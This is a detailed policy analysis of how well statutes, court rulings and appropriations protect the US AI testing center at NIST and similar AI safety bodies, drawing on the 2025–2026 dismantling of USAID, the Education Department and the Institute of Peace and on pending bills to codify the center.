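The same goes for the US center's survival of a change of government that looked hostile. The center opened under a Democratic president and a Republican House, and in 2025 it faced a Republican president whose party also controlled Congress. Lewis's 2002 estimates imply that a president of the other party and unified government together multiply the risk of termination by a little over three. Even if this had raised the center's risk to 15% for the year, it would still have had an 85% chance of surviving, so it would take many such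 cases to distinguish resilience from luck.

The American and British bodies may not yet have reached their period of greatest risk. If the risk peaks at about five years, they will reach the peak in November 2028, the month of the next US presidential election. If it peaks closer to twelve years, the peak is still almost a decade away. If Carpenter and Lewis are right about why the risk rises, a testing body is likely to be in most danger after a conspicuous mistake, such as passing a model that then causes serious harm.

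Changes in American law since those data began also complicate the comparison. For much of the period, a president could abolish a statutory agency by submitting a reorganization plan, which took effect if Congress did not act. That authority lapsed after a Supreme Court decision in 1983, so a statute now gives an agency more formal legal protection than it gave most of the agencies Lewis studied. But his data end in 1997, so they include none of the attempts since 2025 to dismantle agencies that Congress created.

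## Can a president dismantle a body that Congress created?

A US president cannot repeal a statute, and so cannot lawfully abolish an agency that a statute establishes. But since January 2025 the Trump administration has emptied or taken over several such agencies while leaving their statutes in place. Employees, board members and states then had to sue, and higher courts often suspended the rulings they won.

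### The shortcut that expired

Presidents could once change agencies more easily through reorganization plans. They submitted more than 100 between 1932 and 1984, and a majority took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025). One of these plans created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970.

Most of these plans took effect unless Congress objected. After the Supreme Court's 1983 decision, Congress rewrote the law to require both houses to approve a plan. No president used that version before it expired in 1984, and none has had the authority since.

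Members of both chambers introduced bills on 13 February 2025 to renew the expired 1984 procedure for reorganization plans, and a House committee approved one of them the next month. If Congress revived the procedure, it would still have to vote on each plan, but strict limits on debate would let a plan pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The expired law does not allow a plan to abolish a statutory program, but the House bill would change the limits on what plans may contain and might remove that protection.

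### What a president can do without a repeal

Even without reorganization authority, a president controls much of what an agency needs in order to work:

- **Staff:** an agency can lay people off under civil service rules, as long as it can still do what the law requires.
- **Functions:** an agency can pay another one to do work for it, but it can't give away a responsibility that Congress assigned to it by name.
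- **Leadership:** a president can dismiss most agency heads and leave their posts empty, although the law limits how long acting officials may fill posts that need Senate confirmation.
- **Work:** an agency can stop doing anything that its statute only permits.

On a small scale, these actions are ordinary management. They become unlawful when together they amount to abolishing the agency, but statutes rarely define that point.

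### USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, had gone through the change that supporters want for the US center. President Kennedy created it by executive order in 1961, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in 1998. Under the 1998 law, President Clinton had one chance to abolish the agency through a reorganization plan. He kept it, and the law then provided for its existence within the executive branch.

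That provision was short, and other laws gave the president, not USAID, most of the power to provide aid. The EU's AI Office has a similar weakness, since its powers belong to the Commission.

Trump froze foreign aid on 20 January 2025. Within weeks, officials working with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, had closed the headquarters of the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) to staff and put most of them on leave. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was canceling 83% of the agency's programs. The State Department took over the rest on 1 July, although Congress had not repealed the 1998 law that established USAID in statute.

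Unions representing USAID staff won a two-week pause on part of the cuts in February. Judge Carl Nichols then lifted it, partly because federal employees generally have to take job disputes to specialized administrative bodies first. In a separate case, Judge Theodore Chuang ruled on 18 March that Musk and DOGE had probably violated the Constitution by dismantling an agency Congress had created. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. One of its three judges agreed that the dismantling was probably unconstitutional, but thought the employees had sued the wrong officials.

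### The Department of Education

The Education Department has a more detailed statute. Congress established it in 1979, created several of its offices by name and gave its secretary a long list of duties. On 11 March 2025 the department announced layoffs that, together with voluntary departures, would cut its staff from about 4,100 to about 2,200. Nine days later Trump ordered the secretary, Linda McMahon, to facilitate the department's closure as far as the law permitted.

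States, school districts and unions sued, pointing to concrete losses such as delayed funding and missing data. On 22 May Judge Myong Joun ordered the department to reinstate the staff because it could not carry out its duties without them. The government accepted that only Congress could abolish the department but defended the layoffs as a way to make it more efficient. On 14 July the Supreme Court suspended Joun's order during the appeal. The majority gave no reasons, and three justices dissented.

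In November 2025 the Education Department signed agreements for other departments to run several of its programs, with the Labor Department taking on much of the work on schools. The next month it called back some of the civil rights staff it had tried to lay off, to help with a backlog of discrimination complaints that it still had a legal duty to handle.

### The Institute of Peace

Of the three, the US Institute of Peace is the most similar to an AI safety body, because it does research and training and has no regulatory power. It also had protection that none of the six AI safety bodies has. Congress made it an independent nonprofit corporation in 1984, and its statute sets criteria for removing board members.

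In February 2025 an executive order listed the United States Institute of Peace for elimination as far as the law allowed. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that Trump dismissed the appointed board members on 14 March without invoking the statutory criteria for removal. The three remaining members, who sat on the board because of their government jobs, replaced the Institute's president and transferred its headquarters to another agency. DOGE staff and other government agents entered the building on 17 March and expelled the old leadership, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*.

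The Institute and five of the dismissed members sued the next day. Judge Beryl Howell denied their request for an emergency order but ruled for them on 19 May. She held that the Institute was not part of the executive branch, that the change of leadership was unlawful and that everything the new leaders had done was void.

The appeals court suspended her judgment on 27 June. It expected the government to win because it thought the Institute exercises substantial executive power. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings* reports that the judges pointed to the Institute's use of "soft power" abroad, including grants and fellowships.

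In September 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided another dispute about dismissals, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In November it refused to restore the parts of Howell's order that would have protected the Institute's assets in the meantime. The administration put Trump's name on the headquarters in December. In September 2026 the ousted leaders asked the court to stop a plan to carve his name into the building, and said the briefing was almost a year behind schedule (The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit by ‘Emergency’ Bid to Keep Name Off New Landmark*).

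On 30 September the court temporarily blocked the carving on the front of the building, and it was due to take up the matter again in November, according to The New Republic's *Trump Denied Another Chance to Carve Name Into Something*. A year and a half after the takeover, the old board had won this temporary block but had not regained control of the Institute.

### What is left of protection from dismissal

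The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service was "inconsistent" with his administration's priorities. By law, a president could remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 decision that had upheld it. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the officials who exercise it. CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that more than two dozen agencies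 have leaders with similar protection.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, ruling the same day against Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Fed's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling, based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. Even under the broader reading, an AI body could not claim a comparable history.

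If Congress created an AI commission that wrote binding rules or took companies to court, a president could therefore probably dismiss its members at will. The law is less clear for a body that only tests models. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes the Court's exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The US center might not qualify. It can't order companies to do anything, but it negotiates agreements with them on the government's behalf, and the appeals court thought that grants and fellowships counted as executive power in the Institute's case.

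The same appeals court may soon clarify this. On 17 November 2026 it heard arguments from two dismissed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance but can't order agencies to change it. Their lawyer said Congress showed it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's executive office (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

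*Slaughter* also left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department or agency head. The director of the US center, who reports to the head of NIST, would presumably be an inferior officer at most. On 10 November 2026, the appeals court upheld one such protection in a case about the government-funded broadcaster Voice of America. A 2021 law bars removing the broadcaster's director unless an advisory board approves. Trump had dismissed six of the board's seven members, so there was no working board to approve the removal when officials tried to remove the director, Michael Abramowitz, in August 2025.

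The government argued that the law was unconstitutional. RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges disagreed because the president can still dismiss the board members who decide whether the director stays. To remove Abramowitz lawfully, Trump would need the Senate to confirm new board members.

Congress could write a similar approval rule for the head of an AI testing center. It would be easier to defend in court than a ban on dismissal without cause, unless the Supreme Court disagrees. But a director also needs staff, and the administration had put Abramowitz and about 1,300 colleagues on leave. The ruling did not settle Voice of America's future (TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*).

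Congress can also regulate how an agency works instead of who runs it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies. A duty to publish evaluations would be more specific than those rules, but it would interfere less with the president's control over officials than a limit on dismissals. A quorum rule, which prevents a board from acting when it has too few members, would be a poor choice for a testing body because a president could stop the tests by dismissing enough members.

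### How long the court victories lasted

A statute lets opponents of a closure sue the government, but a lawsuit helps only if a court orders an effective remedy while the organisation can still be saved.

| Body | Action began | Main ruling against the government | Higher court suspended it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | 20 January 2025 | 57 days later | 10 days |
| Education Department | 11 March 2025 | 72 days later | 53 days |
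| Institute of Peace | 17 March 2025 | 63 days later | 39 days |

In each case the government had about two months to act before the main ruling, and a higher court suspended that ruling less than two months later, while the appeal was still pending. The administration could therefore carry on without having won the appeal.

Two months could be enough to destroy a small testing team. Evaluators of advanced AI are in demand at companies that pay more than the government, and many evaluators would leave rather than wait for an appeal. A court can order an agency to offer them their jobs back, but they may decline.

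### Who could sue over an empty testing center?

A plaintiff needs standing to sue in federal court. A general wish for safer AI isn't enough, because the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy.

Suppose a Commerce Secretary reassigned all but three of the US center's staff and stopped its evaluations, without announcing that it had closed. These are the people most likely to object:

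| Possible plaintiff | What they lost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Their jobs or duties | They usually have to use the civil service system, which can restore a job but not the center's program |
| Developers | Free testing | They have little reason to sue a government whose goodwill they need |
| Researchers and businesses | Published findings | They need a law that entitles them to the findings |
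| States | Technical help in enforcing their own AI laws | They would have to prove a specific cost |
| Members of Congress | The effect of their votes | Courts rarely let individual members sue over this |

The center could not sue either, because it is part of the department that would have emptied it. The Institute of Peace is a separate corporation and could appear in court under its own name. But when Howell refused the emergency order, she pointed out that the institute's lawyers could represent it only if Trump had unlawfully removed the people who hired them, which was the point in dispute (docket, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

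A plaintiff whom the president can't dismiss avoids that problem. Representative Joyce Beatty's position in Congress gives her a seat on the board of the Kennedy Center, Washington's national arts venue. She sued over the addition of Trump's name to the building, and a judge ruled that the board needed Congress's approval to add it. Workers took the name down in June 2026, and in September the judge blocked a second attempt (Mint's *Trump’s bid to put his name on Kennedy Center blocked again*). The executive branch has renamed the US center twice, and nobody had a comparable legal basis to object. Congress could give one of its members a seat on a board advising the center, although the Constitution limits how much power such a seat could carry.

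A plaintiff with standing would also need to show that the secretary had broken a law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), a federal health service had closed a program for disabled Native American children and moved its staff elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review the decision, because Congress had funded the service with a lump sum and had not required the program. A lawsuit over closing the US center would probably face the same obstacle today.

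An act of Congress requiring the Commerce Department to maintain the center would remove this obstacle but create another. In a 2004 case about public land, the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to take a specific action required by law, but can't supervise its general performance. A judge could probably order a secretary to reopen a closed center, but would find it much harder to decide whether three employees were too few.

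It would help more if the law required the center to publish its evaluation of each model within, say, 90 days of finishing it. A judge could easily tell whether the center had done so. The duty could also help researchers establish standing to sue, because the Supreme Court has accepted since 1998 that people can be injured when they don't receive information that a law entitles them to. The researchers would probably have to show how they would have used the information. But the duty would apply only to finished evaluations, so a secretary could avoid it by stopping the tests, unless the law also required testing.

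### What the statutes still achieved

The statutes in these cases still had some effect. Abramowitz's statute prevented his removal, and the Kennedy Center's kept Trump's name off the building. Because of the Education Department's statute, the government had to defend its layoffs as efficiency measures and concede that it could not close the department, which made it harder to justify cutting everything. Even the suspended rulings gave staff a little time and Congress a warning.

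The statutes also make these bodies easier to rebuild. A later president could appoint a new board to the Institute of Peace or rehire staff at the Education Department without a new founding law. The same was true of USAID when it shut down in 2025. All three would still need money from Congress, and USAID would have to replace experienced staff and reopen offices in dozens of countries.

A statute would help the US center less in this respect, since a later secretary could already reopen it under NIST's existing laws. But a statute could require the secretary to reopen the center, which would matter if the next administration had no strong view on AI testing and would otherwise leave it closed.

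## Can a legislature or government starve a body whatever its legal basis?

Both a legislature and a government can deprive a body of money, whatever its legal basis. A statute can oblige a government to keep a testing body, but it rarely supplies the money. In the United States, Congress votes the money separately, and the executive then has some control over how much of it an agency spends. The US center, which has no statute of its own, has received $10 million a year under both Biden and Trump. Over the same years, Congress gave NIST's laboratories, which have a statute, much less than it had authorized.

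### The US center's money, year by year

The US government's fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025.

| Fiscal year | What the president requested | Allocation for the center | NIST's own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing for the institute, which did not exist yet | $10 million | $857.2 million |
| 2025 | Roughly $50 million more for AI safety work at NIST | $10 million | $857.2 million |
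| 2026 | A cut of $150 million to NIST's research | Up to $10 million | $843.9 million |
| 2027 (proposals only) | An end to NIST's program for small manufacturers | House committee: up to $15 million | House committee: about $725 million |

Congress did not fund Biden's proposed increase for 2025. It passed a full-year stopgap law that kept most accounts in this part of the budget at their 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The law lacked the usual statement explaining how agencies should divide their money, so NIST had more freedom to cut the institute's funding. The institute's allocation still stayed at $10 million, FedScoop reported.

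For 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's total budget by $325 million, or 28%. It complained that NIST had funded teaching materials for a "radical climate agenda", MeriTalk reported. Congress refused, by votes of 397–28 in the House and 82–15 in the Senate, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Trump signed the appropriations act on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year and after a 43-day government shutdown. In a shutdown, most employees of an agency that depends on yearly appropriations are barred from working, even as volunteers, whether or not a statute established the agency.

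Money for NIST's own research fell by $13.25 million even though the agency's total budget rose from $1,157 million to $1,847 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows that $663 million of the $690 million increase went to projects that individual members of Congress had chosen, such as laboratories and buildings in their districts. NIST planned to protect its work on critical and emerging technologies, which normally include AI, and to make the cuts elsewhere.

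Congress has not yet agreed on funding for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee reported its bill on 15 May 2026, with $77.3 billion for all the agencies the bill covers. The Senate committee published its version on 12 November, with $81.1 billion. For now, the government is running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

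Congress has not authorized a specific sum for the center in any of these years. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Representative Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Twenty-six organizations, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, several universities and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators in April 2026 to give the center more than its current $10 million (ARI (2026)).

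### A ceiling without a floor

The 2026 spending act gives NIST's research account a single sum. An explanatory statement that the appropriations committees published alongside the act provides "up to $10,000,000" of that sum for the center to advance research, standards and testing.

"Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so NIST could spend $2 million on the center, or nothing. The same statement sets a minimum of "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI work as a whole, but NIST could meet it by spending $2 million on the center and $53 million on AI research in its other laboratories.

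Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as one from a House–Senate conference committee. Neither kind of statement is law, but agencies usually follow conference statements because the committees that write them also write the next year's budget.

Congress can set a funding ceiling and also require that the money be spent. In 1972 it authorized sums "not to exceed" $5 billion for sewage treatment in one year and $6 billion in the next, and separately provided that those sums "shall be allotted" to the states. President Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency to allot less than half of the money. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the agency had to allot the full amounts. The statement about the center contains a ceiling but no similar requirement.

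The center gets somewhat more protection from the rules on moving money during the year. Under the 2026 act, agencies need approval from Congress to eliminate a program or cut its funding or staff by more than 5%, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. For a program with $10 million, any funding cut above $500,000 would need approval. But it is unclear what the 5% would apply to if NIST planned from the start to give the center only $6 million. NIST could argue that it had cut nothing, since $6 million is within "up to $10 million".

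The rules requiring committee approval mainly secure advance notice, because Congress has not been able to give its committees a legally enforceable veto over agencies' actions since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision on legislative vetoes. The House Appropriations Committee's report on the 2027 bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), describes the process as resting on "comity between the Congress and the Executive Branch". The committee warns that without comity it may write detailed limits into the law and remove agencies' flexibility altogether.

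Under the report, agencies are also expected to give 30 days' notice before reorganizing or renaming an office. The center appeared under its new name 17 days after Trump signed the "super intelligence" order. If the same rule applied then, NIST could have met it only by notifying the committees before Trump signed the order.

The explanatory statement gives members of Congress an agreed figure to ask about, which makes a cut harder to hide. The statement can also assign work. For example, MeriTalk reports that the 2026 agreement directs NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models.

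The House committee's proposed $15 million for 2027 could be a cut for the center, because NIST would also have to use that money for a grant program for securing AI chips and verifying their location. If the grants cost $6 million, the center would have $9 million left, less than it has now. The same bill would reduce NIST's total budget by $547 million, so the center might also find it harder to borrow staff or equipment from the rest of the agency.

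Even the full $10 million would cover only 40 specialists if each cost $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, and it would leave nothing for computing. Kratsios told lawmakers in July that AI experts can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted the center to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Obernolte thought the center would eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

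### What Congress authorized for NIST and what it paid

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which both parties supported, provided money for semiconductor subsidies. It also authorized five years of growth for NIST's laboratories, at about 7% a year, but left the funding for that growth to later spending acts.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NIST's laboratories | Provided for NIST's own research | Shortfall |
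|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $1,048 million | $857 million | 18% |
| 2025 | About $1,121 million | $857 million | 24% |
| 2026 | About $1,199 million | $844 million | 30% |
| 2027 | About $1,283 million | $725 million (House committee's proposal) | 43% |

The gap widened every year because authorized funding kept rising while actual funding stayed flat and then fell. The shortfall broke no law. It is easy to miss because NIST's whole research account received $1,249 million in 2026, more than the authorized amount, but about a third of that was for projects sought by members of Congress.

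House Appropriations Committee Democrats point out that the Republican majority's 2027 proposal provides $119 million less for NIST's own research than the 2026 level. Republicans proposed this cut even though AI, which NIST studies, is among their party's priorities.

If Congress passed Obernolte's bill and then gave the center about 70% of its authorized funding, the same share NIST's laboratories received in 2026, the center would receive $14 million. That is slightly less than the maximum the House committee has proposed for it without an authorization.

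Congress can also fund work without first authorizing an amount. Its authorization for NIST's AI work suggested funding levels only through 2025, but Congress still set aside at least $55 million for that work in 2026. An authorization can help supporters by giving them a figure to cite, but appropriators can provide less than that figure or provide money when there is none.

### Holding back money that Congress has voted

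The president can try not to spend money that Congress has appropriated, which is called impoundment. Nixon did this so often that Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974. The act lets a president delay spending for limited reasons, such as unforeseen events, but not because he dislikes the program.

To cancel the money permanently, the president has to ask Congress for a rescission. He can withhold the money for up to 45 days in which Congress is in session while it considers the request. If Congress does not pass a bill in that time, he has to release the money.

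In June 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion in spending it had already approved. Congress cancelled $9 billion the next month. The Senate vote was 51 to 48, which was enough because a rescission bill under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 does not need 60 votes to end debate. A simple majority can therefore cancel part of the funding in a spending deal that needed 60 votes to pass.

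About $1.1 billion of the canceled money belonged to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported local radio and television stations. The corporation had a strong legal basis in a 1967 statute, which provided for it as a private nonprofit corporation. Congress also funded it two years in advance to shield it from political pressure, but this gave it no protection once a majority in Congress wanted the money back. Within days of the rescission the corporation announced that it would wind down, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it, although Congress had not repealed the statute.

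Late in the fiscal year, a president may not need that majority. Most appropriations for running agencies expire on 30 September, so if he sends a rescission request at the end of August and withholds the money for 45 days, the funds expire before Congress has to decide. This is called a pocket rescission. The Government Accountability Office considers it illegal, while the administration argues that the 1974 act allows it.

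Trump tried a pocket rescission on 28 August 2025 with $4.9 billion of foreign aid. Judge Amir Ali ruled a few days later that the administration had to spend money that was about to expire. On 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion, over three dissents. The majority thought the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 probably barred aid groups from bringing this kind of lawsuit. The order was preliminary and did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal, but most of the money expired four days later.

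If private groups cannot sue, enforcement falls mainly to the head of the Government Accountability Office, who can go to court under the 1974 act but did not in 2025. The office did publish findings, including one in June that the administration had unlawfully withheld money from the Institute of Museum and Library Services. Trump had ordered the institute, which has its own statute, reduced to the minimum required by law.

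That dispute went better for the agency. Twenty-one states sued, and in November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled the dismantling unlawful. The agency restored its canceled grants the next month. The states could point to specific grants they had lost, but nobody outside the government has a comparable claim on the US center's budget.

A pocket rescission would be a poor way to cut off the center's funding, because Congress has traditionally made NIST's research account available until NIST spends it, so the money would not expire on 30 September. Delay is a more realistic problem. The 2026 agreement required agencies to submit spending plans within 45 days, or by 9 March. Gates and Szakal's presentation of 27 March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, lists NIST's plan as still under review in the executive branch. Such reviews are routine and this one may have been harmless,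 but a team can't easily hire people while it waits for its budget.

Officials could shrink the center without impounding funds by telling NIST to spend the money on other AI research. NIST would still spend the $55 million as Congress had asked, but the center would have fewer testers.

### A statutory agency that asked for no money

Congress seems to have found a way to protect the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which it created by statute in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect people from abusive lending and other financial practices. To keep banks from lobbying the bureau's budget down every year, Congress let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a cap that rises with inflation. The cap was about $823 million for fiscal 2025. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024.

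Under the statute, however, the bureau's director decides how much money is reasonably necessary, and the Federal Reserve transfers that amount. In February 2025 Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, the bureau's acting head. Vought requested no money for the next quarter, saying that the bureau could operate on the roughly $712 million it already had. He could cut off new funding this way without a vote in Congress or a dispute over impoundment. He also closed the bureau's headquarters and told the staff to stop most of their work.

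In April the bureau's leaders sent dismissal notices to almost 1,500 of its approximately 1,700 employees. Judge Amy Berman Jackson had already ordered the administration not to dismantle the bureau, and she blocked the layoffs the next day. An appeals panel overturned her order in August, but the order stayed in force during further review, and in December the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case. The courts protected the bureau's employees for longer than they protected employees of the agencies in the previous section.

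In July 2025 Congress also cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half, which would have lowered that year's limit from $823 million to about $446 million. Republicans did this in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so the 60-vote threshold that normally protects a statute did not apply.

In November the administration went further, and the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve had nothing to transfer to the bureau. The statute lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department took to mean profits, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses. Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December and held that the bureau could not use it to avoid requesting money. In January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million.

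The bureau's statute was useful because it gave the judge detailed duties to enforce and a funding mechanism to interpret, but the money depended on a request from an official whom the president could dismiss. A law for an AI testing body could instead provide a fixed sum every year without a request. Congress could still repeal that provision, but an acting director could not cut off new money by asking for zero.

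### Longer budgets elsewhere

Britain, the EU and Canada plan spending over several years, which makes it easier to hire people and buy computing power, but none of these plans guarantees the money.

| Body | Money | Period | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Up to US$10 million a year | Fiscal 2026, extended by a stopgap to 11 December 2026 | Congress in each spending act; NIST and the Commerce Department during the year |
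| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | June 2025 spending review, covering day-to-day budgets to March 2029 | The Treasury and the minister in charge |
| EU AI Office | An initial €46.5 million, announced in 2024; more than 125 staff | EU budget for 2021–2027 | Parliament and the Council in the yearly budget; the Commission by moving posts |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million, announced in 2024 | Five years from fiscal 2024–25 | The cabinet in its next budget; Parliament in yearly votes |

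The Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts the US center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The British institute's recruitment notices give its funding as £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The US center has a little less than one-eighth of that, so the comparison is roughly right.

The comparison somewhat understates the American effort, because the British institute also uses its money for grants to outside researchers, while the center can draw on the rest of NIST. NIST's total AI funding, $55 million, is almost two-thirds of the British figure, but much of it pays for standards and measurement work that has little to do with testing the most advanced models.

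The British spending review is an agreement between the Treasury and the departments. Parliament votes each year only on broad totals, so a minister can usually move money away from the institute without asking MPs. The Treasury can also reopen the agreement after an election or an economic shock. A British government rarely fails to get its budget through the Commons, so the institute doesn't face American-style shutdowns.

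The AI Office gets much of its money from Digital Europe, an EU program for technology such as supercomputers and cybersecurity, and many of its staff hold ordinary Commission posts. Its legal claim to "adequate resources" doesn't guarantee a particular sum. The current seven-year budget ends in December 2027. The Commission has proposed folding Digital Europe into a much larger competitiveness fund, where AI supervision would compete with industrial projects for money. All 27 governments must agree on the next budget and the European Parliament must consent, so any one government can delay the deal but can't cut the Office's funding alone.

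Canada originally committed C$50 million to its institute over five years. That averages C$10 million (about US$7 million) a year, which is less than the US center's budget. The plan, which ends in March 2029, is a cabinet commitment that Parliament funds one year at a time. A new government could cancel the remaining years in its first budget, though it would have to honor grants that CIFAR had already signed with researchers.

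## What would the bills to codify the US center change?

Several bills in Congress would write the US center into statute. The one that has gone furthest, H.R. 9363, would bar the Commerce Secretary for five years from closing the center and would require the center to do testing that is now optional. But it would have prevented little of the damage of 2026, because the government could still have fired the director, left the post vacant and stopped publishing evaluations.

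### From one Congress to the next

Members of both chambers first tried to codify the center in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act on 11 September, two days after its introduction, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so the institute had no statutory basis when Trump took office 17 days later.

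At the hearing in January 2026, Obernolte said it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Over the next five months, members of Congress put forward four texts to give the center a basis in law:

- Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, two Democrats and two Republicans, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February. Besides codifying the center, it would have NIST build teams to attack and defend AI systems, and would make it easier for the government to hire technical experts, MeriTalk reported.
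- The *American Leadership in AI Act*, H.R. 8516, followed on 27 April. It packages more than 20 earlier proposals, and its first section after the title deals with the center.
- Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on 4 June.
- Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June. His four co-sponsors included Babin, the Science Committee's chairman, and the Democrat Valerie Foushee.

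The June draft was the most ambitious. The center would have licensed private auditors to check whether developers of the most powerful models were managing catastrophic risks. Developers would also have had to report serious safety incidents to the center. But the draft ran to 269 pages, also covered subjects such as school curriculums and worker retraining, and would have overridden some state AI laws. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it might have gone to eight House committees as a single bill. Its drafters therefore split it into 11 bills, with the center in H.R. 9363.

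Splitting the draft separated the center from the dispute over state laws, which was an advantage that neither Britain's planned AI bill nor Canada's AIDA had. The center lost a good deal in the process, though:

| | June draft | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Commerce Department, no agency named | NIST |
| Authorized funding | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029, including oversight of auditors and developers | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 |
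| Fees | From auditors and large developers | None |
| Experts hired under special pay rules | No limit | 15 |
| Publication | Periodic summaries of audit findings required | Evaluations optional |
| Expires | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

*The FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, covers incident reports and the licensing of auditors. It would give both tasks to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could also write binding rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that the only basis for the new office is a single line in the bill's definitions.

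If Congress passed both bills, the legislation would describe the center in more detail but give the under secretary stronger powers. The Commerce Department would then contain one body that tests models and another that oversees the companies making them. The two bodies could work well together, but the under secretary would need technical staff and might prefer to hire a separate team. The center already has to share cyber testing with the NSA, CISA and the Treasury.

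### Where the bills stand

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June 2026 by 29 votes to 0. The committee says members first adopted amendments on standards for AI agents, on research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and on tracking AI systems that do AI research on their own. All three add subjects to the center's work, but none, as the committee describes them, concerns the director, publication or funding.

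Obernolte withdrew two of his amendments. One would have raised the authorization from $20 million a year, which he called "insufficient", to $100 million. The other would have removed the limit of 15 experts. Roll Call reported that he said it was too early to know the right figures and that they would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. Babin also wanted more money for the center but worried that the bill's chances could suffer if the committee set the wrong sum. The unanimous vote is therefore good evidence that members support having a center, but weaker evidence that they agree on its size.

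Saxena reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them into one bill for a vote in December. On 24 November, the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* (2026) reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* that he and other House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The article gives the center's funding as $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, the same as in the June draft. Either the combined bill has gone back to those figures or the newspaper was describing the older text.

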